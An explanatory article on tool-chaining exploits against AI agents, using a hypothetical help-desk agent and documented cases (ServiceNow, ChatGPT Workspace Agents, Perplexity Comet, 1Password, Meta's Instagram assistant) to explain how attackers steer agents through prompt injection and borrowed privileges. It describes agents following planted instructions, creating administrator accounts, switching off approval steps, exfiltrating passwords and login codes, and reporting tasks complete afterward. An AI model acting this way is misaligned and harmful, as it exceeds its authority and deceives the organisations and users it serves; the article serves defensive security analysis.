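# Tool-chaining exploits against AI agents

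## What a tool-chaining exploit is

A tool-chaining exploit is an attack on an AI agent that uses a series of tool calls, in which the result of one affects a later one, to cause an effect nobody authorised. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it finishes a task. A tool call is a request to an outside function or programming interface (API), with named arguments and a returned result, such as a web search or a request to send an email. The attack usually starts with a harmless step. For example, someone who has no right to create accounts in a company's directory can still email the company. If one agent both reads the mail and creates accounts, that person may be able to use an email to make the agent create an account.

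Chatbots without tools do not have this problem, because they can only answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trip, where a language model alone writes a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, and hundreds of companies have since adopted it. Adding a tool to an agent is now easy, but each new tool creates combinations with the existing ones that usually nobody has examined.

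### The loop

The model starts with a request and a list of tools, each with a description and a set of arguments to fill in. It picks a tool and writes the call. Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the model's input. The model then reads the longer input and picks again, until it produces a final answer instead of another call. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated testing for dangerous chains, stresses that, unlike a script, the model chooses both the tools and the arguments while the task is running, so two runs on similar inputs can take different routes.

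A hypothetical help-desk agent at a company of a few hundred people has eight tools. It can search the web and files (`search_web`, `search_files`), read and send email (`read_mail`, `send_mail`), read and write files on a shared drive (`read_file`, `write_file`), open accounts in the company directory (`create_user`), and assign permissions to accounts (`assign_role`). Staff email it about lost files and new employees, but anyone with its address can email it too. Six tool calls, each ordinary on its own, can create an administrator account that nobody requested.

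A tool result can influence later calls in two ways. First, the agent can copy a value from the result into a later call's arguments. For example, after opening a message about a broken printer, it might copy the printer's model number from the `read_mail` result into the arguments of `search_web`. Second, the result can lead the agent to make a call it otherwise wouldn't have made. If the same message mentions that the sender started on Monday and has no account yet, the agent may call `create_user`, which nobody had in mind when the task began. No value has to be copied from the message for this to happen, because the name on the new account could come from the staff list on the shared drive. Someone who traced only copied values would then find no link between the email and the account, even though the agent created the account because of the email.

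### Sources, sinks and carriers

Security analysts have long described ordinary programs in terms of sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where it can do damage. For an agent, a source is a tool whose results may contain text written by an outsider, and a sink is a tool whose effect matters for security. At the help desk, `search_web` and `read_mail` are sources, while `create_user`, `assign_role` and `send_mail` are sinks.

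The three file tools are harder to classify. `search_files` and `read_file` can return an outsider's text if the agent saves customers' attachments to the shared drive, even though both tools look internal. `write_file` matters for security if it can overwrite a document that staff or other programs rely on. A tool's label therefore depends on the deployment, and changing a folder's permissions can change it. Definitions also vary. Wu and colleagues count a tool as a sink only if its inputs can reach a high-risk operation in the code, such as one that executes commands. That rule could exclude an account-creation tool, which is among the most dangerous tools at a help desk.

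The simplest link between two calls is a direct dependence, in which a field returned by one call becomes an argument of another. Wu and colleagues give the example of a search that returns a web address, which a download tool then takes as input. At the help desk, the sender's address in a `read_mail` result becomes the recipient in `send_mail`. Both ends of the link appear close together in the log, so a reviewer can match them by eye.

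An indirect dependence runs through a carrier, which is a file, record or memory that stores content from one call until a later call reads it. Wu and colleagues list files, database records, caches and retrieval indexes (searchable stores where agents look up documents). If the help-desk agent saves an attachment with `write_file` on Tuesday and opens it with `read_file` on Friday, the Friday result looks like a company document. The attachment's outside origin is lost unless some system recorded it. The Friday task may also belong to a different employee, who never saw the email.

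An agent's own memory can also carry an attack. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and was still shaping its behaviour weeks later.

### How content becomes an instruction

Most known ways of steering a chain rely on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives web search as an example of indirect injection, since a search adds outside text to the model's input. *Agentic AI* (2025), from the software security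 non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), attributes the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions in agents.

That lack of separation follows from the loop. The user's request and the text of a stranger's email reach the model as parts of one long input. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and train the model to distrust the text between the marks, but the model still has to interpret the email to do its job. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread in which one message contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads the thread, then collects earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the organisation. It has permission to read and to send, and nothing checks whether an outsider's message could be the reason for sending.

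A chain can also go wrong without any planted instruction. For example, a web page might give a false contact address for a supplier, and the agent might copy it into `send_mail`. A filter that looks for instructions in incoming text would miss this because the false address is not an instruction.

### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is the older name for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had a licence to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite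 the billing information.

Hardy finds a flaw in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse all output to another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot check only for the billing file's name, because the directory holds other sensitive files and staff will add more. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and its user, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

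Tymshare's programmers added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, which helped until some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

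The help-desk agent is in the same position as the compiler because `create_user` runs with the agent's administrative rights, no matter who wrote the text that led to the call. An attacker who writes to the help desk may influence which operation runs as well as its inputs, whereas the user at Tymshare controlled only a file name.

OWASP describes the agent version as one in which the agent has higher privileges than the user and someone tricks it into unauthorised actions on that user's behalf. OWASP recommends narrowing the agent's rights and checking that the person submitting the prompt may perform the requested action. These measures work against a junior employee who asks for too much, but they do much less when an administrator asks the agent to clear their mail and a stranger's message leads it to call `create_user`. The check passes because it covers only the administrator, who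 is allowed to create accounts, and not the stranger who wrote the message.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, comes closer to this case. It gives the first formal account, for programming languages, of what it means for a system to be free of confused-deputy attacks. It also relates this to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted results. In the help-desk case, the test is whether the stranger's text influenced the call, regardless of the administrator's rights.

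### Who can steer a chain

An outsider who plants content controls only part of what a source returns. This attacker does not write the user's request, usually cannot see the agent's tools, and has to wait for the agent to read the email or page. The attacker therefore has little control, but almost anyone can attempt this kind of attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that agents facing public channels are more exposed to untrusted inputs than agents inside an organisation. The help-desk agent works inside the company but is also more exposed because it has a public mailbox.

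An attacker who makes or compromises one tool in the chain controls everything that tool returns and sees every argument the agent passes to it. The tool's maker can also use its description to influence the chain before the tool runs. According to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, misleading descriptions make agents select tools unreliably, and agents choose persuasively described tools more often. The same guidance includes a scenario in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

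A dishonest user writes the request that starts the chain and can often watch the outcome and try again. This user lacks authority, which the agent supplies. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access and does both. Nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to delete logs. The untrusted text arrives in the request, so controls that examine only tool results would miss it.

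An attacker who has taken over an agent's identity may not need the chain. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, and the Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. With the help-desk agent's credentials, an attacker can call `create_user` directly. According to OWASP, such access bypasses the agent's conversational interface and its guardrails, so making the model more cautious would not help. A stolen staff account instead puts the attacker in the dishonest user's position, with whatever trust the agent gives the real employee.

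### What sets it apart from a bad call and from automation

In a tool-chaining exploit, every call can pass its own check even though the calls together cause harm. A single bad call is easier to recognize, because the wrong person asked for it or it contains an argument no policy should allow. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that a user has asked to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the company's machine. In an example from OWASP, an agent retrieves sensitive data through one interface and puts it into a response that users can see, although each interface enforces its own restrictions.

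The line is not perfectly sharp, because a strict enough rule on a chain's final call would stop the chain. But the help desk creates accounts and assigns roles as part of its normal work, so a rule that blocked the attack without considering what came before would often block that work too.

Conventional automation also passes results from step to step. A script for new employees might take a name from a personnel form, create the account and email the manager. A forged form could lead the script to create a false account, but it could not make the script search the shared drive or grant a role it was never written to grant, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps and decided which field goes where. With an agent, an attacker may be able to change which steps are taken as well as the values passed between them.

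The list of calls also doesn't show whether an attack took place. An honest account request and a fraudulent one can produce the same calls in the same order. They differ in who determined the arguments and whether anyone authorized to approve the result did so. Agents can also combine tools harmfully with no attacker present. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of unanticipated sequences that turn minor errors into major ones. These failures are not exploits, though some of the same controls will catch them.

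### Names in the security lists

The closest current category is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", ASI02 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, December 2025). Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as using legitimate tools in harmful sequences that stay "in policy" and within the right permissions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists "unsafe chaining" as one form of it. OWASP's separate threat catalogue has a similar and easily confused entry, T2, "Tool Misuse".

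One exploit often falls under several entries. The planted email falls under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", which OWASP (2025) calls "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its announcement. The borrowed administrative rights fall under ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", and a poisoned memory falls under ASI06, "Memory and Context Poisoning". Someone searching incident reports for tool chaining should look under all four.

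OWASP also keeps an older list for applications built on language models in general. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains first in the 2026 edition and that "excessive agency", the older category to which OWASP relates tool misuse, is third. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for that edition. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which sells products in this area, said in the announcement that excessive agency was the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly. He advised limiting what a fooled agent can reach before it acts.

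## How search, email, file and admin tools can produce an unauthorised account

A technician asks the help-desk agent to clear the day's onboarding requests. One of the requests in the mailbox is fake. It comes from an outside address and says a contractor needs an account to maintain the servers, but nobody at the company has hired this contractor. The agent treats the request like the others. Six tool calls later, the contractor has an administrator account and the sender has the sign-in link.

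The company is invented, but its mix of tools is realistic. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent for the business platform ServiceNow that has knowledge-base tools and tools for managing users and groups. Okta, whose software manages employee accounts, offers a server that connects agents to its administration functions (Okta, 2025). One of the server's sample requests is to add a new employee to the engineering group.

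### The six calls

The agent begins with `read_mail`, which returns the false request along with genuine ones. The message gives a name, a job and a reply address, but not the other details the directory requires for a new account, because an outsider doesn't know what they are. The agent looks for them with `search_files`, finds the company's onboarding procedure and opens it with `read_file`. The procedure lists the required fields and the role for each kind of job, including an administrator role for people who maintain servers. The agent then calls `create_user`, which returns an account ID and a one-time sign-in link, and passes the ID to `assign_role`. Finally, it uses `send_mail` to send the link to the address in the email, since a new contractor has no company mailbox yet.

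| Call | What came in | What came out | Whose authority | Why it looked normal | Missing check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | The technician's request to clear onboarding mail | A false request with a name, a job and an outside address | The agent's access to the help-desk mailbox | Reading the mail was the task | Accept onboarding requests only from signed-in staff |
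| `search_files` | A query for the onboarding procedure | The procedure's location | The agent's access to the shared drive | Every new account requires this procedure | Keep internal documents out of any task that has read outside mail |
| `read_file` | The procedure's location | The required fields and the role for each job | The agent's access to the shared drive | The agent needed the fields | Make a manager's approval a required field, filled only from the personnel system |
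| `create_user` | The name and job from the email, arranged as the procedure requires | An account ID and a sign-in link | The agent's right to create accounts | The technician had asked for onboarding | Find an approved entry for the contractor in the personnel system |
| `assign_role` | The account ID and the administrator role named in the procedure | Administrator rights for the new account | The agent's right to assign roles | The role matched the stated job | Have a named employee approve each administrator role |
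| `send_mail` | The sign-in link and the outside address | A message that gives the sender the link | The agent's right to send mail as the help desk | New contractors have no company address | Send sign-in links only to the address in the personnel system |

The later a check stops the chain, the more the attack leaves behind. If the check blocks `assign_role`, an ordinary account already exists. If it blocks `send_mail`, an administrator account already exists, and although nobody can sign in to it yet, someone has to find and delete it.

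The account ID passes directly from one call to the next, while the outside address appears in the first result and isn't used until the last call. The email's claim that the contractor is due an account is never passed as an argument, although it is the reason the agent called `create_user`. Kong and colleagues list three typical weaknesses in chained calls, all of which the false request exploits: unchecked content that passes from one tool to another, false context in the agent's reasoning, and early text that steers the agent towards administrative tools.

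### Why no single call stands out

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that the attack is harder to detect because each call looks harmless by itself. The obvious alternative is to catch the email before any later calls run.

That is hard because the email asks for the same kind of thing the technician asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this similarity matters. In its main example, a user wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes. An attacker could add an instruction to print something irrelevant, or one that moves the starting time by an hour. The researchers built attacks like the second, which stay close to the task, for existing language and agent tasks and compared them with baseline attacks that had fixed goals. Each attack got three attempts per task. The attacks that stayed close to the task succeeded more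 often against all seven models, on both language and agent tasks. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the baseline attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases and attacks seeking a plausible wrong answer succeeded in 36.7%.

A help desk could therefore pass a test made of crude injections and still create the contractor's account. The program that wrote the attacks in the experiment did have an advantage over an outsider, because it knew the user's request and, for agent tasks, the tool descriptions. But anyone who writes to a help desk about onboarding can make a good guess at what the agent will be doing when it reads the message.

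OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that a planted email, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing when the user asked for research into that day's mail about a new-employee process. OpenAI argues that recognising such a message becomes as hard for a filter as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Here that context is whether the company hired the contractor, which a filter cannot determine from the email alone.

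### An honest request with the same calls

The same morning, another contractor writes from a private address. A manager hired her last week to maintain the servers and recorded the approval in the personnel system. The agent reads her message, finds the procedure, opens it, creates the account, assigns the administrator role and sends the link to the address she wrote from. These are the same six calls in the same order, with the same kinds of arguments. An auditor with both logs but no access to the personnel system could not tell which account was fraudulent.

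The two requests are therefore a good test for any control, which should stop the false contractor while still letting the company onboard honest ones by email. Several plausible controls fail this test. A ban on sending links to outside addresses blocks both requests, while a check that the technician may create accounts allows both. Asking the technician to confirm each account could work, but only if the technician looks at the personnel record. A confirmation screen that repeats the email's claims would make the two requests look equally legitimate.

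The company could also give the agent access to the personnel system and instruct it to look people up. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far to rely on such checks. It describes 507 simulated business tasks with a cooperative user and no attacker. In one type, an employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent must verify the employee's role, existing access and required approvals before granting it. Software inspects the final state of the records, so an agent gets no credit for a convincing reply if it changed the wrong thing.

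Claude Opus 5, the best of 18 models, completed 66.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 47.5% on all twenty attempts. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so nothing in the conversation or the individual calls revealed the failure. The scores cover tasks ranging from hotel bookings to insurance claims and don't measure how often a model granted access it should have refused. Still, if agents miss required steps this often when everyone is honest, ordinary software should check the personnel record before `create_user` runs, so that the model cannot skip the comparison.

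### What the chain needs

The false request depends on four conditions: outsiders can write to something the agent reads, internal search supplies the details they lack, the agent has more authority than they do, and nothing compares the new account with an independent record. Removing any one of these disrupts the chain, though at different points, and some removals hinder legitimate work much more than others.

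If the company accepted onboarding requests only from signed-in employees, `read_mail` would never return the false one and the chain would stop at the first call. The honest contractor's message would be blocked too, but her manager could file the request for her, which many companies would find acceptable. However, the same false claim can also arrive in customers' attachments on the shared drive or in web pages, so the company would have to close or separate all of these routes.

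If the agent lacked `search_files` and `read_file`, it would reach `create_user` without the required fields. The directory would reject the call, or the agent would ask the technician for help. This is the least dependable place to stop the chain, because a former employee may remember the procedure and put every detail in the email, and the agent might learn what was missing from an error message. Removing the tools would also hinder legitimate onboarding, which requires the same procedure. Still, internal search matters more to the attack than its harmless appearance suggests, because it lets a stranger who knows nothing about the company's roles obtain a correctly completed account.

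This is a confused-deputy attack, like the one on Tymshare's compiler, because the agent has more authority than the attacker. Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's support software that relied on the same mismatch. An outsider wrote a support ticket, and an AI feature acted on the ticket with the privileges of the employee who had invoked the feature.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose checking whose authority a call exercises and for what task, as well as which credential it uses. They distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where content came from, and they want both used in deciding whether to allow each call. For the false account, the first record would show nothing wrong, since the technician delegated onboarding to the agent and the agent has the right to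 create users. Only the second would show that a stranger chose the person the account was created for.

If the agent could act on each email only with its sender's rights, the directory would refuse the false request at `create_user`. It would also refuse the honest contractor's request, because she has no rights yet. Running the agent with the technician's rights would stop neither request. Removing the agent's right to assign administrator roles would stop the chain at `assign_role`, but the stranger could still end up with an ordinary account. Okta's server checks immediately before each call that it has been granted permission for the operation. This limits what the agent can do overall, but both requests would pass, because the same agent makes them with the same permissions.

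The remaining change is to check an independent record of approvals, which the US standards institute NIST has long asked organisations to keep. Under the account management control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, designated people approve requests to create accounts, roles have prerequisites, and access depends on a valid authorisation. The company in the example has such approvals in its personnel system, but none of the six calls checks them. If software checked them before `create_user`, the false request would stop at the fourth call and the honest one would continue. This is the only one of the four changes that separates the two requests without changing how people submit them. It also fits OpenAI's advice to ask what controls a human in the same job would have, since a new help desk employee would presumably have to find an approval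 before opening an administrator account.

The comparison has to cover the address and role as well as the name. Otherwise, a stranger could use the name of a contractor the company really did hire, and the record would match even though the link would go to the stranger. Meta's AI-assisted account recovery for Instagram did not compare addresses and sent password-reset links to addresses not on file, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026).

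The sender must also be unable to change the record, either directly or through the agent. If the agent can use `write_file` to edit a contractor list on the shared drive, one email could lead it to add a name and a second email could then pass the check. The personnel system works because the agent cannot write to it. When a value from the email matches an approved entry there, the company has grounds to trust that value for this one purpose. Accepting it on that basis is called endorsement.

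### Why an account is worse than one leaked file

If the email had instead led the agent to send a single document outside the company, the company could not get it back, but the loss would usually be limited to what the document contained that day. A file containing passwords, though, could be as damaging as an account. An account keeps working after the agent's session ends, so the stranger can sign in directly and read new documents as staff write them, without fooling the agent again. Deleting the email, retraining the model or switching off the agent would not close the account.

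The security non-profit MITRE, which catalogues attackers' techniques, treats creating cloud accounts as a way to keep access to a victim's systems. MITRE's *Create Account* (2020) explains that the new credentials give attackers a second way in that doesn't require remote-access software on the victim's machines. The hacking group LAPSUS$ created global administrator accounts at its targets for this purpose.

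With an administrator role, the stranger may also be able to add credentials, change roles or open more accounts, so that deleting the first account no longer removes their access. The agent's log ends at `send_mail`. The stranger's later actions appear elsewhere, under a contractor's name, and investigators can trace them back to the email only if the company kept a record of the connection.

MITRE suggests watching for account creation followed by a role assignment and new credentials, especially when automation performs them. The false request and every legitimate request the agent handles closely fit this pattern, so the alarm would go off all day at this help desk unless it also checked the personnel system. Watching only for administrator roles could miss an attack, because attackers sometimes create accounts with access to just a few services to reduce the chance of detection.

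Unlike the victim of a leaked file, the company can end the stranger's access by disabling the account once it finds it. NIST's account-management control calls for regular account reviews and for disabling accounts that have expired or no longer belong to anyone. An expiry date on every contractor account would limit how long an overlooked one stayed usable, unless the stranger had already used the administrator role to extend the date or create another account.

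## Documented cases in which chained calls changed or took over accounts

Researchers have reproduced much of the help-desk example in products that companies already use. In one demonstration, an outsider with no login got an agent to create an administrator account. In others, an agent gave away a login code, changed the password to a vault of other passwords, or built a second agent that followed the attacker's instructions. The researchers reported all of these to the vendors. Only one attack covered here has confirmed victims. It took over Instagram accounts in spring 2026 and may not have involved a tool chain.

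### A false administrator at ServiceNow

Employees can write to ServiceNow's chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so the platform has to identify the sender. AppOmni, a security company, found two weaknesses in that step and gave the name BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) to their combination with a powerful built-in agent. ServiceNow had given its newer connections for AI agents the same secret key at every customer, so anyone who learned the key could send messages to any customer's connections. The connections then matched each sender to an employee by email address alone. If an outsider supplied an administrator's address, the platform treated them as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

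AppOmni judged that these weaknesses were of fairly little use to an attacker by themselves. The outsider could write to human support staff in the administrator's name, for example to request an account for a contractor, but couldn't read the replies, which went to a preset address.

Agents made the flaw much more serious. Through the same chatbot connection, the outsider could reach ServiceNow's internal workflow for running agents. The workflow ran any active agent the impersonated employee had permission to use, even one the company had never released to a chat channel.

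One such agent came with the product and had a tool for creating records in any database table. ServiceNow stores both users and their roles as records. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, asked the agent in one request to create a user and make that user an administrator. The agent created the user, received the new record's ID, and used that ID to create a second record assigning the administrator role. The tool required confirmation each time, but the outsider could supply that too. Costello then reset the new account's password through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in.

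These are the same two steps as `create_user` and `assign_role` at the help desk, and the second again depends directly on the first. The outside attacker couldn't read the replies to learn the new user's ID, but the agent had the ID and passed it to the next call.

The attack began with an authentication failure, not prompt injection. The platform misidentified the sender as an administrator, and the agent obeyed the request, as it was supposed to. A control that marked web pages and email as untrusted would have let the request through, because the platform had already attributed it to an administrator. AppOmni says that requiring a second factor when linking a sender to an account would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. A tool without access to the user and role tables would have stopped this version of the attack at a later stage.

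AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials, removed the stock agent and emailed its customers. Customers who host the software themselves had to install the update. AppOmni warns that companies may have built equally powerful agents of their own, which the fix does not cover.

GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a public database entry with ServiceNow's own description, confirms the impersonation and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The entry doesn't describe the agent's calls, so that account rests on AppOmni. AppOmni also calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so that ranking deserves more caution than its technical account.

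### A ChatGPT link that built an agent

An attack on ChatGPT in 2026 also worked by passing off the attacker's text as a trusted user's request. With ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, an employee describes an agent in ordinary language and a conversational builder sets it up. The agent can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how an attacker could put instructions to the builder inside a link to ChatGPT's website. When a logged-in employee clicked the link, the builder carried out the instructions as if the employee had typed them.

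The builder created an agent from a stock template and attached services the employee had already connected. No consent screen appeared, because the employee had previously given consent. The builder then switched off the approval that Outlook normally required before the agent could send mail. It published the agent, gave it overlapping schedules so that it ran every five minutes, and started it in preview mode. Preview mode was meant for testing, but it carried out real actions in the employee's accounts.

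In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the attacker controls the forged agent by email alone. The agent checks the employee's mailbox for the attacker's messages, follows the instructions in them and emails back the results. In the demonstration, it mapped the company's staff and projects, then found a merger term sheet and a company-wide list of employees with their pay. It also found passwords in Slack messages and sent colleagues a Teams message that appeared to come from a coworker and led to a fake login page.

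This chain worked without creating an account in the company directory. Like an unauthorised account, the agent had an employee's access and kept working after the employee closed the page, but a search of the directory for new users would have missed it.

Zenity Labs identifies two missing controls. The builder should have asked the employee before acting on text from a link. This would have prevented cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request the person never intended. The instructions the builder was following also should not have been able to change the approval settings, since an approval step does little good if the text that calls for a dangerous action can also turn it off.

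Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity, the parent company of Zenity Labs, sells products that it says detect the risky settings and the forged agent's behaviour.

### A support ticket that reached a stronger agent

In an earlier ServiceNow case, which AppOmni published in November 2025, the attacker was a junior employee who did not impersonate anyone. The employee could file tickets but could not read other people's. AppOmni put instructions in the description of one of the employee's tickets and waited for an administrator to have an agent process it. This is second-order prompt injection, in which planted text sits in a stored record until someone with more rights asks an agent to read it.

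The agent that opened the ticket could only read and summarise. The planted text instructed it to look for other agents if it couldn't finish the job alone. ServiceNow's software has a component for finding other agents, which found one that could read and update records. This second agent opened a ticket that the junior employee had no right to see and copied its contents into the employee's own ticket.

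In other tests, AppOmni got an agent to assign roles, up to administrator, to a malicious user and to email records outside the company. AppOmni gives the individual steps only for the copied ticket, so the evidence for the role assignment is weaker.

ServiceNow's agents run by default with the rights of whoever started the task, here the administrator, which makes this a confused-deputy attack. Three other defaults helped the attack: the available language models supported calls between agents, agents released to the same channel joined the same team, and each released agent was visible to the rest of its team. An administrator could have connected a harmless agent to a powerful one without knowing it. The summarising agent had no sink among its own tools, so anyone who checked only those tools would have judged it safe.

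ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's tests, but nothing separated the agents that read outsiders' text from the agents that can change records. AppOmni recommends putting them in different teams and requiring a person's approval for privileged tools, since the attack works only when those tools run without approval. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation, so customers had to make the changes themselves. AppOmni's article also promotes its monitoring product, but the recommended changes don't require it.

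### A login code read from the mailbox

A browser agent has few named tools, but opening a page, reading it and filling in a form are also tool calls. The accounts it can act on depend on which websites the user is logged in to. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can summarise the page a user is viewing. In 2025, it passed part of the page to the model without separating that text from the user's instructions.

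*Agentic Browser Security*, published by Chaikin and Sahib in August 2025, demonstrates how a Reddit comment could make the AI browser Comet give an attacker access to a user's Perplexity account. The comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user opened the page and asked for a summary, Comet read the user's email address from their Perplexity account page and used it to request a login code from Perplexity. It then opened the user's Gmail, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could read the reply and use it to take over the account.

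The agent passed the address from the first page as an argument of the login request, then posted the code from the mailbox in a public comment. One-time codes protect an account only if nobody but its owner can read the mailbox, and here the same agent could both request a code and read it. The help-desk agent could do something similar if other company systems sent their login codes to the help-desk mailbox.

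Comet acted with the user's authority on every site, so the browser protections that stop one website from reading another's data didn't apply. Chaikin and Sahib say the browser should have treated the page's text as untrusted, checked the model's proposed actions against the user's request and asked the user before sensitive steps. They also ask why an agent needs access to email to summarise a discussion. Removing that access during the task would have broken this chain even if the model had followed the planted text.

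Chaikin and Sahib reported the vulnerability to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but a retest showed that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was gone, but after publication the researchers found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and reported it again. They work for Brave, which is developing its own browser agent and so competes with Perplexity.

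### A calendar invitation and a password vault

A few months later Zenity Labs used the same browser to reach a more valuable target, the password manager 1Password. 1Password had partnered with Perplexity in September 2025, and its browser extension could log Comet's users in to websites. In *PerplexedBrowser*, the attack arrives as a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions much further down. Zenity Labs calls it a zero-click attack, but it depends on the user asking Comet to handle the invitation while the extension is unlocked. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the vault's website.

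In the simpler version of the attack, Comet opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed the password and sent it with the username to a server that the attacker controlled. It then returned to the calendar and reported that the task was complete.

The longer version took over the vault itself. Comet opened the account settings and started a password change. The extension filled in the current password, and Comet entered a new one chosen by the attacker. Signing in to 1Password on a new device also requires a Secret Key, which the company generates on the user's device and cannot recover. But after a password change, 1Password offers the user a recovery document that contains the key. Comet read the key and the account's email address and sent them to the attacker.

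A second login factor would have stopped the attacker from signing in to the stolen vault account, but it would not have stopped Comet from reading entries in a vault that was already open. Zenity Labs considers a rule that blocks the agent from chosen websites the strongest available defence, because the rule applies however the model interprets its input.

Perplexity added such a rule for business customers in February 2026, along with better detection of planted instructions and stricter confirmation of sensitive actions. 1Password decided in November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability, because the attack broke neither its encryption nor its login system. In January 2026 it still published an advisory and added settings that let users turn off automatic sign-in and require a prompt before the extension fills in a password. The strongest of these protections were off by default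 at the time of publication. The finding supports the case for the kind of product Zenity sells, although here too the main recommendations are settings in other companies' software.

### Attacks on real victims

The best-documented attack on real users went through Meta's AI support assistant. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, Meta announced in March 2026 that the assistant would serve all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords. Hackers then shared videos of someone simply asking it to link a new email address to another person's account. The accounts reported at the time as taken over included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

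The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The true number may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its figure for that state as an upper bound because the account owners may have made some of the logins themselves. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe from this attack because a new password alone wasn't enough to log in.

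Whether this was a tool-chaining exploit depends on what the assistant did between the request and the reset. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* describes two steps, in which hackers had their own address linked to an account and then reset its password. If the assistant made both calls and the reset relied on the newly linked address, this was a short tool chain, with the account record carrying the address from the first call to the second. Meta's letter describes only the misdirected reset link. In it, Meta says the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the addresses.

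In either version, the attacker was a dishonest user who asked for something the system should have refused, and no planted text was involved. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, comments that the case hardly counts as prompt injection and advises companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in a single step. Meta switched the tool off and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attack. It then made the affected users confirm their identity and choose new passwords, and promised to repair the address check before bringing the tool back.

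Attackers also appear to be trying indirect prompt injection on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found planted instructions on live pages. Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

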